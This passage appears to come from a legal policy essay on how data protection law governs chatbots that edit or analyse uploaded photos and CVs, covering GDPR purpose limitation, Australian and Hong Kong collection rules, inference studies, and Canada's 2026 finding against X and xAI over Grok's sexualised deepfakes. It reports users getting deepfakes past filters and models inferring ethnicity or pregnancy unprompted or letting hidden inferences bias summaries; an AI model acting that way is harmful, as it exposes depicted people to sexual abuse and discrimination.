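The purpose must also be legitimate under other laws. Where making a sexualised deepfake is a crime, a request to make one fails this requirement, so there is no need to compare it with the original purpose of the colleague's holiday picture. Brightening the picture should pass, but whether a request for the place name passes still depends on the circumstances.

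The two views often produce the same result, but they can differ when the user has a good reason to go against the depicted person's wishes. For example, a politician might claim to have spent a week at work, and a user might upload a holiday photo the politician posted for friends that week and ask where it was taken. Under the further-use view, this use may be incompatible because checking a public statement has little to do with sharing a holiday photo. Under the new-collection view, the politician's expectations are only one consideration, and the public interest in the answer could outweigh them. Special rules for journalism may help a reporter under either view, but the same problem can arise for a tenant checking a landlord's story.

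The new-collection view is the better reading of the GDPR for a hosted service, mainly because of Article 14. Its drawback for the colleague is that the provider itself initially weighs the interests and has a commercial reason to favour its own.

### British changes and the EU's Digital Omnibus

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely settles this question for UK law. Under the amended purpose limitation rule, further processing is tested against the purposes for which that controller collected the data, even if it did so through a third person. Further use of the holiday photo is therefore tested against the provider's purpose at the time of the upload. The colleague's reason for posting the photo can still affect whether the processing is fair and has a legal basis.

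The Act also moved the compatibility test to a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR. It keeps the five factors but adds a list of new purposes that count as compatible without the controller having to weigh those factors. The list covers purposes to which the person has consented, research and archiving with safeguards, and certain public interests set out in an annex, such as responding to an emergency, detecting crime or protecting a vulnerable person. Tighter conditions apply if the controller originally collected the data on the basis of consent. Even if the new purpose is compatible, the controller still needs a legal basis for the processing.

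These exceptions might help a police force that already holds a missing person's photo and wants a model to identify the place, but they don't help a user who wants a model to undress a colleague in a photo. The Act also relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions, as the law firm Howes Percival notes in *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, but editing a photo is not normally a decision about the person in it.

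In the EU, the Digital Omnibus would make a more limited change to purpose limitation. The GDPR already presumes that reuse for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest is compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, makes clear that such reuse needs no separate check under Article 6(4). An ordinary chatbot request does not fall into any of these categories. The draft also does not resolve whether an upload is a further use or a new collection.

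The wider package has moved slowly since the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. By June, the draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contained amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The governments' position followed only in October. White reports that it includes safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and clarifies the lawful ground for training. In *AI*, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb objects that the governments are creating "massive loopholes for AI".

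As of early December 2026, the GDPR amendments are still a proposal. The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has adopted a position. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, the Parliament paused its talks after disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but that now looks very unlikely for this package.

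### Plans and single outputs

Even if lawyers agreed on which purpose counts, purpose limitation might be the wrong tool for judging an individual answer, because it concerns what a controller plans to do with data. The Working Party describes purpose specification as an internal assessment that the controller completes and documents no later than the time of collection. Suppose a provider offers photo editing, prohibits sexual images of real people and records this in its documentation. If a user then obtains a deepfake by wording the request cleverly, the provider's filter has failed, but its purpose has not changed.

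This objection also has a practical side. The five factors call for judgement about relationships, expectations and possible harm, and no human reviewer could apply them to every prompt in the seconds before a chatbot answers.

The reply relies on data protection by design. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to take measures both when they choose the means of processing and "at the time of the processing itself", so a provider has to make its limits work while the model is running, as well as write them down beforehand. The ICO considers it key to this approach that each kind of processing has a specific and clear purpose. Its report on agents adds that design choices, such as which data and tools a system can access, affect how data protection law applies. Connecting an agent to databases it does not need for its task is one example of poor design.

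The provider also does not need a new legal assessment for every prompt, because it can assess types of request in advance and build the results into the system. The Working Party recommends rules of thumb based on what a reasonable person would find acceptable. A provider could allow ordinary edits, answer questions about a stranger's mole with general medical information, and refuse to undress real people. It would still need a policy for requests to name places, since neither always allowing nor always refusing them seems satisfactory.

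Under this approach, individual outputs are evidence of whether the design works. A single deepfake obtained after many attempts is weak evidence of a design failure. If thousands of users obtain deepfakes with a plain request, the provider either has failed to build its stated purpose into the product or is pursuing a wider purpose than it admits. In the second case, the Working Party would judge it by that wider purpose.

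This answers the objection well, but it changes what the colleague can complain about. Article 25 takes account of cost, the state of the art and the risks to people, so it does not require a system that never fails. Purpose limitation then mainly governs the design of the service. A complaint about one image would be stronger if it relied on the lack of a legal basis or on unfairness.

### A purpose for the model itself

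Another option is to limit the trained model as well as the file. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint in philosophy and law, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose new legislation to do this. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from voice recordings, which patients volunteered for clinical research. The researchers anonymise both the data and the model. An insurance company then acquires the model and uses it on people who call its hotline.

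The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it does not stop the hospital from transferring an anonymous model, but it does apply when the insurer analyses a caller's voice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that this protects applicants much, since they may have to consent to the analysis to get insurance. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model.

Under one proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and show that the new model follows them. Developers of models that could be reused in high-risk ways would also register with a supervisory authority. These rules are meant to control the power that comes with possessing a model that can be applied to anyone, including people who contributed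 nothing to its training.

For a specialised model, such a rule could be useful at upload. The insurer could not run the hospital's model on a caller's voice, whatever the caller had agreed to. No one would have to interpret a prompt or guess a user's intentions, because the insurer's use would clearly be outside clinical research and treatment.

The proposal is much harder to apply to general-purpose models. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, developers have trained foundation models on almost all publicly accessible data on the internet, which people published for many different reasons. A strict reading of the rule would make most of these models unlawful. If developers could avoid that result by declaring "general assistance" as the model's purpose, the rule would restrict hardly anything, which is the same problem that arises with "answering the user's request".

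Limiting a model to its original purpose may also fail to prevent harm to the person depicted. An image model trained for photo editing arguably stays within its purpose when someone uses it to undress the colleague in a photo. And the rule could block reuse that most people would welcome, such as neurologists adapting the hospital's voice model to detect Parkinson's disease. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that firm limits would encourage data-driven research by protecting its results from abuse. That is plausible for patients deciding whether to share their recordings, but a developer that has published a model's weights has little means of enforcing those limits.

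## When an inference from an upload counts as unfair collection

When a chatbot identifies the beach in the holiday photo or interprets the mole on the colleague's shoulder, it produces personal data about the colleague that nobody uploaded. On the better reading of the GDPR, the provider collects the photo when the user uploads it. It may also collect data a second time when the model adds information about the colleague, whether right or wrong. If this counts as collection, the provider has to justify the new information separately; otherwise, it has only used a photo it already had.

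### Generating as a form of collecting

The distinction matters in Australia, where organisations must collect personal information by lawful and fair means and a separate rule governs its use. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, states in its *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* that an organisation collects personal information when it uses AI to generate or infer it, even if the information is false. OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principle 3* (2026), a chapter of general guidelines updated in May, applies the same reading to anything an organisation creates or infers from information it already holds.

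The organisation may generate personal information only if it is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities, and convenience is not enough. It must use lawful and fair means, and it must obtain the information directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. Generating sensitive information, which includes information about health and ethnic origin, usually also requires the person's consent. If an AI system produces information that the organisation had no right to collect, the organisation must destroy or de-identify it.

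In the photo example, the Act does not cover a private user, but it can cover the provider. The provider would need the colleague's consent to infer information about their health, and it doesn't have that consent. The name of a beach is not normally sensitive information, and a chatbot has no practical way to ask the colleague where the picture was taken. Whether the provider may infer the place name therefore depends on whether the inference is necessary and fair.

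Under OAIC's reading, inferring information can count as collecting it, so an organisation can't avoid asking for consent by deducing the answer from innocuous data. Otherwise, a landlord with no right to ask about an illness could infer it from a tenant's emails, and the tenant would be hardly better off than if the illness had been disclosed. A provider could object that this reading strains the word "collect". Under the Act, an organisation collects information only if it does so for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication, and people usually collect things that already exist. Working something out from a photo looks more like using the photo. OAIC's guidelines are not legislation, and a court could read the definition more narrowly.

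The first data protection principle in Hong Kong's privacy statute requires fair means of collection, a lawful purpose and data that are not excessive. In *Eastweek* (2000), a magazine had photographed a woman in the street without her knowledge and published the picture with mocking remarks about her clothes. The Court of Appeal held that the magazine had not collected her personal data, because it was not compiling information about someone it had identified or wanted to identify. On that reasoning, a chatbot that names the beach in a photo of an anonymous stranger does not collect the stranger's personal data. A request to name the stranger would be different, because its purpose is to identify someone.

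### What makes the means unfair

Australia's Privacy Act does not define "fair". The OAIC interprets fair collection as excluding intimidation, deception and unreasonable intrusion, and then considers all the circumstances. Covert collection is usually unfair, though it may be acceptable in a fraud investigation. Other factors include the risk of harm, the person's vulnerability and whether a website's design manipulates their choices. The OAIC also asks what a properly informed person would reasonably expect. One indication is why the information was originally made available, such as the colleague's reason for posting the photo.

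In 2021, the Commissioner found that Clearview AI's covert scraping of images of Australians' faces was unfair and also breached the consent rule for sensitive information. A tribunal reviewed the case in 2023, and the current guidelines cite the tribunal's decision for the narrower point that scraping counts as collection.

A 2026 determination on rental applications covers pressure in more detail. It concerned IRE, whose platform 2Apply had processed over 8.5 million tenant applications, according to JWS's *Digital Bytes* (2026). The Commissioner found that the platform had asked for details it did not need, such as gender and visa expiry dates, and that its means of collecting information were unfair. She took into account how the online form presented its questions, and that tenants cannot choose which platform their estate agent uses. The determination is under review, so her reasoning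 on these factors may be overturned. Job applicants are in a similar position to tenants, because few would risk losing an interview by objecting to the recruiter's software.

Even a very brief automated analysis can count as collection, and it can still be lawful. In February 2026 a tribunal held that Bunnings, a hardware chain, collected shoppers' biometric information through facial recognition even where its system held the information for only milliseconds. The tribunal also accepted that Bunnings could collect it without consent for the limited purpose of combating serious retail crime and violence. In 2025 the Commissioner ruled against the retailer Kmart's use of similar technology to catch refund fraud, and that decision is under review. Both disputes concern consent and necessity more than fair means.

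All these companies set out to gather particular kinds of information about large numbers of people, whereas a provider whose chatbot guesses at an illness just once has no such plan. The provider's position is weaker if it knows users regularly ask for such guesses and has built nothing to prevent the chatbot from making them.

### The European route through fairness and sensitive data

The GDPR reaches a similar result without depending on the word "collection". Inferring something about an identifiable person is processing, so the controller has to do it fairly and on a legal basis. In *Másdi* (2024), a Hungarian case about Covid immunity certificates, the Court of Justice read the duty to inform people under Article 14 as covering data that a controller generates itself, as well as data from third parties. A company that infers something about a job candidate may therefore have to tell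 the candidate, unless an exception applies.

As in Australia, fairness depends largely on what people can reasonably expect. For sensitive traits, the stricter rules of Article 9 also apply. The leading case on inferred traits is C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online, including the names of partners. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that publishing data liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly is processing of sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it added that Article 9's prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the controller was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore gains little by arguing that a model's inference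 was wrong or that nobody requested it.

Read literally, C-184/20 could make almost any CV sensitive, because a surname can point to ethnicity and a volunteering job to religion. The GDPR's preamble is narrower on photographs, which it does not automatically treat as sensitive biometric data. The EDPB made a workable distinction in its 2019 guidelines on video cameras. Footage of someone in a wheelchair is not sensitive in itself, but Article 9 applies once someone processes the footage to deduce a sensitive trait. That distinction may not hold, because the guidelines predate the judgment, whose wording is broader. It would suit generative models, though, because Article 9 would start to apply when the model infers the trait from the file.

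### What models can infer

The wide reading of C-184/20 becomes less workable as models improve, because more data can then reveal sensitive information. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites this result as one of its starting points. Researchers have recently tested how much models can infer from a name or a single photograph.

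Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models on names from the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. Each sample had 10,000 people, divided equally among four racial categories, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Given only full names, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly classified 82.8% of the Florida sample. A standard statistical method that combines surnames with census data for the voter's county correctly classified 68.2%.

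The error rate varied by group. When the model also had the voter's county, it correctly identified 92.3% of Hispanic voters in Florida but only 72.8% of Asian voters. In a Lebanese sample, it identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 12.2% of Roman Catholics. A recruiter relying on such guesses would be wrong about some groups far more often than others. Dasanaike asked for the classification directly, so the figures measure the ability to classify people and cannot show how often a model would mention ethnicity unprompted.

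The rest of the document also contains clues. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of inferring sensitive attributes from people's texts, lists school and career timelines among the evidence for someone's age in its instructions to the model. Most CVs contain both, so deleting the name and date of birth before uploading would help only in part. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, cite research in which attackers recovered supposedly removed details from the remaining context.

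For photographs, the most informative study is *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models reveal a location when they should withhold it. The study used 1,200 real photographs, most of them with people in them. Human annotators decided how precisely a model should locate each one: the exact place (usually acceptable for a famous landmark), only the city or country, or nothing more precise than a continent (as for a protest). Two annotators who judged the same 200 images agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

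The researchers then put location questions to leading models of 2025. When asked only where a photo was taken, GPT-5 revealed more than the annotators thought right for 47.6% of the images. It placed 28.7% of them within a kilometre of the true location. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score for matching the annotators' level, at 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too much in only 11.5% of cases but too little in 39.2%. Most models overshared more when the questions narrowed step by step, from country to city to exact spot. Under that method, o3 gave an exact location for 97.2% of the photos whose owners, in the annotators' view, had not meant to share one.

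Those models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may be better both at locating photos and at judging when to withhold a location. Still, the study shows that a model can gain one ability without the other. Its annotations also show that people can apply a fairly consistent standard of reasonable expectations to a photo without knowing who is asking. Such a standard would not identify every stalker, but it would let a chatbot name a landmark and give only the country for a family picture in a garden. A total ban on locating pictures would be hard to defend, since the practice also helps with disaster response and geography teaching, as Grainge, Waheed and colleagues note in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*.

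### Which inferences people accept

Reasonable expectations are partly an empirical matter. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Their software extracted facts from each person's messages, drew further conclusions from those facts and linked every conclusion to the messages behind it. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the software added six that it scored as especially sensitive. The participants rated the resulting 215 inferences (one was missing) for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise and comfort, then took part in interviews and a sketching exercise.

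The participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.74 on average) than with intrusive ones that did not (3.17). They also did not accept every inference they considered accurate, and thought 23 of those 166 were of little use for the system to know. They were much happier for the AI platform to use an inference to improve conversations (3.75) than for advertisers to target them with it (2.58) or for outside tools to act on it (2.34).

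These results fit the regulators' emphasis on expectations and necessity, but they are less informative about the colleague in the holiday photo. The participants had typed the messages themselves, saw every inference and had chosen the service, none of which is true of a depicted person. Monteiro and colleagues also warn that their sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and that commercial systems may produce different inferences. In one case, however, a participant had pasted in a job description written by someone else, and the software wrongly attributed a detail from it to the participant. Anyone who uploads material about another person risks the same confusion.

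### A CV with an unwanted guess

Suppose a company's recruiter uploads a CV and asks for a summary. The CV gives a name, two degrees, four jobs and a note that the candidate can start in October "after family leave". The model returns a good summary, then adds that the candidate is probably of Turkish origin and may be pregnant. The company holds the CV to judge whether the candidate can do the job.

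If the recruiter had asked for those guesses, the case would be fairly easy. The OAIC lists inferring information for the purpose of discrimination as an example of unlawful collection. The means would also be unfair, since the candidate does not know about the inference, would not expect it and has little power to object. In the EU, the inference would need an exception under Article 9, and explicit consent from someone hoping for a job is rarely freely given. The resulting rule is to refuse to infer ethnicity or pregnancy from a job application, and a system can apply it without determining anyone's intent.

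One respectable reason to infer ethnicity from names is to check for discrimination. A company may want to know whether its hiring disadvantages an ethnic group, and researchers use name-based estimates in their studies of discrimination. But the company can invite candidates to state their ethnicity voluntarily and keep the answers from the recruiter. This is more accurate than guessing from names, and in Australia being able to ask directly would itself count against the inference. An outside researcher who has only a list of names has a better case for estimating, particularly if the results are published only as totals.

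Fairness cannot forbid every requested inference about the candidate, though. A recruiter who asks whether she has enough experience to lead a team is also asking for something the CV does not state, but a candidate for a manager's job expects the recruiter to consider it. Age is an intermediate case, because anyone can roughly estimate it by adding up the years of experience. A usable rule therefore needs to depend on both the trait and the purpose of the document. For a CV, it could allow inferences about skills and experience and exclude those about health, family plans and origin.

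The unrequested remark is a different problem, because the recruiter's request was proper. The company could argue that it did not solicit the information, but that would not help much in Australia. In OAIC's example of an AI tool that takes meeting minutes and happens to record a private conversation, the organisation must destroy or de-identify what it did not need. The same should apply to the remark about pregnancy. But deletion comes too late for the candidate if the recruiter has already read the remark. A rejected candidate might then suspect that it affected the decision, with no way for the candidate or an honest recruiter to prove whether it did.

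The provider is better placed to prevent this, and necessity is a clear test for it to apply. Summarising a career does not require a guess about pregnancy, so the output should not contain one. When summarising a document about someone other than the user, the system could leave out any sensitive trait that the document does not state. If the candidate mentions chairing a Turkish business association, the summary may mention it too, without adding a conclusion about ancestry.

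The same rule would do harm in other cases. A patient who uploads their own list of medicines for translation would probably want to know that two of them are dangerous together. That warning is useful, even though it is a health inference the patient didn't request. Whether it is fair depends on whether the document is about the user, which the file may not reveal, and on whether withholding it could hurt someone. An exception for urgent health risks would cover the medicines but not the pregnancy, since the recruiter has no role in the candidate's medical care.

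The hardest inference to regulate is one that the model makes internally and never shows. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes an inference that the candidate may be pregnant and the provider logs it, the provider has a record about the candidate, and both Australian law and the GDPR should apply much as they do to a visible answer. It is less clear whether they apply to hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes while processing an input, because these may exist only for a moment and nobody can read them without special tools.

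Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied such tools to the photographs from Yang and colleagues' study in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict the annotators' preferred level of disclosure from the hidden states of four open models just before they answered. For Llama-3.2-11B, the probe was right 58.4% of the time, while the model's answers matched the annotators' preference only 38.7% of the time. The other three models showed the same pattern. The experiment did not look for hidden guesses about ethnicity, but it shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to the information it has computed.

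The *Bunnings* ruling, which might suggest that even momentary hidden states are collected information, concerned a system that deliberately computed face templates to compare them with a database. A language model, by contrast, will probably represent something about the origin of a Turkish name whatever its task, as a human reader would. If that alone were unfair collection, no model could lawfully read a CV. Such a rule could also defeat the safeguards, because a system has to recognise a protest before it can withhold its location.

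The candidate still has reason to worry about hidden inferences. A model might write a less favourable summary because it inferred a pregnancy, without mentioning the pregnancy. Fairness gives a workable rule if it applies to the effect of an inference. Under that rule, the provider may let the model process the clues, but must not store a sensitive conclusion or let it influence what the recruiter reads about the candidate's abilities. A recruiter cannot check this from a single summary, but the provider can at least change the name or remove the line about family leave, run the same CV again and see whether the summary becomes more favourable.

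## The Canadian finding against Grok

On 11 June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X Corp. and xAI had broken PIPEDA, the Canadian privacy statute with the "appropriate purposes" rule. It had investigated Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. The central issue was how much a provider must do before launch to stop its model misusing people's pictures. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) contains the fullest published reasoning so far on what a generative tool may do with pictures of other people.

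### How image editing reached other people's photos

Grok has been able to produce images since August 2024. People could use it through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a thread on X. Answers from the chatbot and the app stayed private unless the user shared a link, but @Grok replied in the thread, where anyone with access could see the result. xAI added image generation to @Grok in March 2025 and image editing about a month later. A new model in July, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving the person's face from the original picture.

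On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures in X, including pictures other people had posted. It took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. They no longer had to save someone else's picture and upload it before editing it.

Within days, users were making sexualised deepfakes of women and children, and outside estimates put the total in the millions. The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December. The regulator opened complaints against both on 15 January 2026. It was already investigating X over the use of personal information to train AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026).

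X and xAI are American, but PIPEDA applies to foreign organisations with a real and substantial connection to Canada. X had about 8.8 million daily users there and xAI about 1.3 million, and both companies earned money from them. The regulator added that X could also collect and use information about Canadians who used neither service. The law therefore protects depicted people who have never had an account.

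### Consent from the person in the picture

PIPEDA generally requires a person's knowledge and consent before an organisation collects, uses or discloses their personal information. It defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The regulator held that a deepfake meets this definition because it appears to be about a specific person, even if what it shows is false. EU law leads to the same result.

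Under the regulator's guidelines, organisations must generally obtain express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The regulator found that all three conditions applied. Sexualised deepfakes are sensitive, and they can lead to psychological harm, blackmail or the loss of a job. People would not reasonably have expected this use because, the regulator said, they had most likely posted their pictures for "a completely unrelated purpose", such as sharing a vacation photo with friends and family. Some had not posted the pictures themselves.

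The colleague's reason for posting the holiday photo therefore matters in Canada too, although PIPEDA has no compatibility test like the GDPR's. The reason is evidence of what the colleague would expect, and so of what consent a company needs, but it does not bind everyone who later handles the photo. This approach avoids the European dispute over whether an upload is a further use of the colleague's data or a new collection by the provider.

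Neither company had a process for obtaining consent from the people depicted. They argued that obtaining it was the users' job, because users bear "primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X added that the user initiates and determines any processing when asking @Grok for an image. Both also argued that people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes, for which PIPEDA would not require the companies to obtain consent.

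The regulator rejected all of this. PIPEDA applies to organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities, and xAI states in its privacy policy that it collects the files and images users supply. The companies had also developed and hosted the tool and made it available to their users. They were therefore accountable for what it generated and had to ensure that the people depicted had given valid consent.

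This is convincing on who collected the pictures, but it does not fully rebut the argument that the user determined the purpose. That gap could matter more under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The bill would make an organisation accountable for information if it "decides to collect it" and determines the purposes. A provider might then argue again that only the user determines them. The argument about personal use would still fail, because the bill's exemption for personal or domestic purposes covers only individuals. Its artistic exemption covers organisations, but only when their purposes are solely journalistic, artistic or literary, which would be hard to show for a paid chatbot.

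### From image editing to an inappropriate purpose

The regulator applied the "appropriate purposes" rule in subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA using four factors that the Federal Court had set out in *Turner v. Telus Communications*. The first factor, the sensitivity of the information, was already settled.

The second was whether the companies had a legitimate need or a genuine business interest. xAI said its purpose was to develop and provide AI services, and X said its purpose was to connect users, advertisers, creators and businesses. Both said they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The regulator accepted that image and video generation served their general purposes and was a legitimate interest. But it held that this interest did not extend to a tool that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes.

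The regulator then asked whether the companies could have achieved the same ends with less intrusion on privacy, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. It compared Grok with the same tool equipped with robust safeguards before launch, and concluded that the safeguards would likely have prevented the deepfakes while leaving users with an image editor. It gave no cost figures and named no rival product that had achieved this, but the conclusion is plausible because an editor that refuses to undress real people loses little of its ordinary usefulness. It is less certain how reliably a company can make an editor refuse.

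Finally, the regulator weighed the loss of privacy against the benefits. It acknowledged that verifying consent might be impractical on a general social network or a freely accessible chatbot, but held that this difficulty did not reduce the companies' obligations, particularly since their own choices had created it. If they could not check consent, they should have prevented Grok from generating the images. Since the companies had done neither, the regulator found that the harm clearly outweighed the benefits. The consent rule thus became a design requirement, much like data protection by design in the GDPR.

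### A purpose or a foreseeable effect

The decision depends on how the regulator described the purpose. It asked whether a reasonable person would accept the companies handling people's information to run an image service "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes. In ordinary language, a purpose is what someone is trying to achieve, not everything their product can do. Car makers sell cars that can break the speed limit, but few people would call speeding the purpose of the business. The regulator did not find that either company wanted the deepfakes. On a strict reading of subsection 5(3), it might have had to accept image editing as the purpose and rely on the lack of consent alone.

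The best answer to this objection is the subsection's wording, which refers to purposes that are appropriate "in the circumstances". Those circumstances can include what a tool will predictably do once many people can use it. xAI had also recognised part of the danger, noting in its privacy impact assessment (an internal study of a product's risks) that a language model could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. The lawyer Samra, of the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, takes the decision as a sign that companies may have to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

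In substance, the regulator was judging a foreseeable effect. That is defensible, since the four factors are largely about harm and alternatives, and a company could otherwise escape the rule by declaring a harmless purpose. But being capable of harm can't be enough to break the rule. That would prohibit almost every general-purpose model, since almost all of them can guess at a stranger's illness or write a cruel message. The case against Grok was strong because the harm was severe and predictable, and because blocking it would have taken little away from ordinary users.

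Bill C-36, introduced four days after the decision, would give this reasoning a firmer legal basis. Its version of the test would cover the "manner" in which organisations handle people's information as well as their purposes. The proportionality factor would also take account of the measures a company has adopted to reduce the loss of privacy. Blaney McMurtry's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains that the test would widen from why a business uses data to include how it does so. Under that wording, a regulator could accept photo editing as a purpose and still object to the way a company offers it.

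### What the companies had assessed and built

X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model, but it did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the launch. The updated assessment cited the events of December as evidence that X's incident response worked, a claim the regulator rejected.

xAI had assessed Grok in general, but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account involved no new data processing, only another way to reach existing functions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada agreed about the processing but still thought that @Grok needed its own assessment, because it published its answers in the thread. The same edit can do much more damage when the tool posts it under the original photo than when one user sees it in a private window.

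xAI's assessment also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. One of those safeguards limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that abusers would be more likely to use an account that xAI could block. This might deter an isolated offender. It would not do much when large numbers of logged-in users requested such images at once, a possibility that xAI had not considered.

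The companies had other protections before December. xAI's rules prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner", and its systems filtered requests and outputs and used databases of known child abuse images. Such databases can help find copies of known images but are of little use against newly generated ones. The companies also removed prohibited content and took action against the accounts responsible.

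On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted the account's image generation to paying X users. On 14 January it extended the block to the chatbot inside X and the separate app. The regulator considered a delay of more than ten days too long, given how many images Grok may have produced in the meantime.

In March, X reported that these and other measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". Without knowing the original number, the regulator could not tell how many deepfakes remained. X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but that figure excludes any that went unreported. xAI supplied no comparable count for its separate app because it had no reliable way to produce one. If months of work under public pressure removed only about half of the violations, effective safeguards may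 be harder to build at "comparable cost" than the regulator assumed in its decision.

### The recommendations and the refusal to suspend

The regulator made five recommendations, and the companies accepted all but the most drastic, while disagreeing with the conclusions behind them.

| Recommendation | Timing | Companies' response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused as unwarranted |
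| Set up a formal process for anticipating and reducing privacy problems in image tools and other new products, beyond sexualised deepfakes | Within six months | Accepted, though they said such processes already existed |
| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards, with statistics on how well they work | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Within six months | Accepted |
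| Report progress on warnings to users and on better reporting and risk assessment | Within three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence. xAI said it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and had stopped non-subscribers from generating images in one part of its app. It was also testing a system that would take the context of a request into account.

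The regulator welcomed these steps but noted that the companies described what the safeguards would improve, or were meant to improve, without showing that they worked. It declared the complaints "well-founded", meaning the companies had broken the law, and did not consider the matter resolved. If the companies received the report on the day it was published, the six-month deadlines end on 11 December 2026.

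The regulator could not force the companies to suspend the tool. It cannot issue orders under the current law, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). It also cannot impose fines. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne asked for both powers and for a legal duty to build privacy into products from the start.

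Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that Dufresne said at the press conference that halving the number of deepfakes was not enough and that it had to fall to "almost zero, if not zero". His remaining option was to go to the Federal Court, a process he called lengthy and expensive. He supported a separate bill to criminalise sexual deepfakes, but argued that criminal law acts only after the harm and does not replace the company's own duties. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he believed the companies were still breaking the law that day. By early December he did not appear to have gone to court, so the reasoning remains a regulator's view that no Canadian judge has tested.

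### Court action and a new privacy bill

A group of women have brought a proposed class action against xAI in California over deepfakes of themselves. In September a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable.

Bill C-36 would change the incentives in Canada by allowing administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Blaney McMurtry. For certain knowing violations, fines could reach $25 million or 5%. Dufresne's office would not impose them, because the bill moves responsibility for private-sector privacy to a new commissioner, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

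None of this will help soon. Members of parliament were only beginning to study the bill on 1 December (Morin, *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude*, 2026), and the law professor Michael Geist expects it to take effect in about 2030 (cited in Parliament Audit, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

### Health guesses and mocking edits

The investigation deliberately excluded other kinds of deepfake, and only the recommendation on new products has a wider scope. But parts of the reasoning clearly apply more widely. Any generated picture of the colleague is personal information, and a provider that hosts the tool can't pass all responsibility to the user. How far the rest of the reasoning applies depends on the request.

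If a user asks Grok what the mole on the colleague's shoulder might mean, the consent reasoning fits well. Health information is sensitive, the colleague posted the photo for another reason, and they could lose a job over a rumour of illness. The provider would need express consent, which it has no practical way to obtain.

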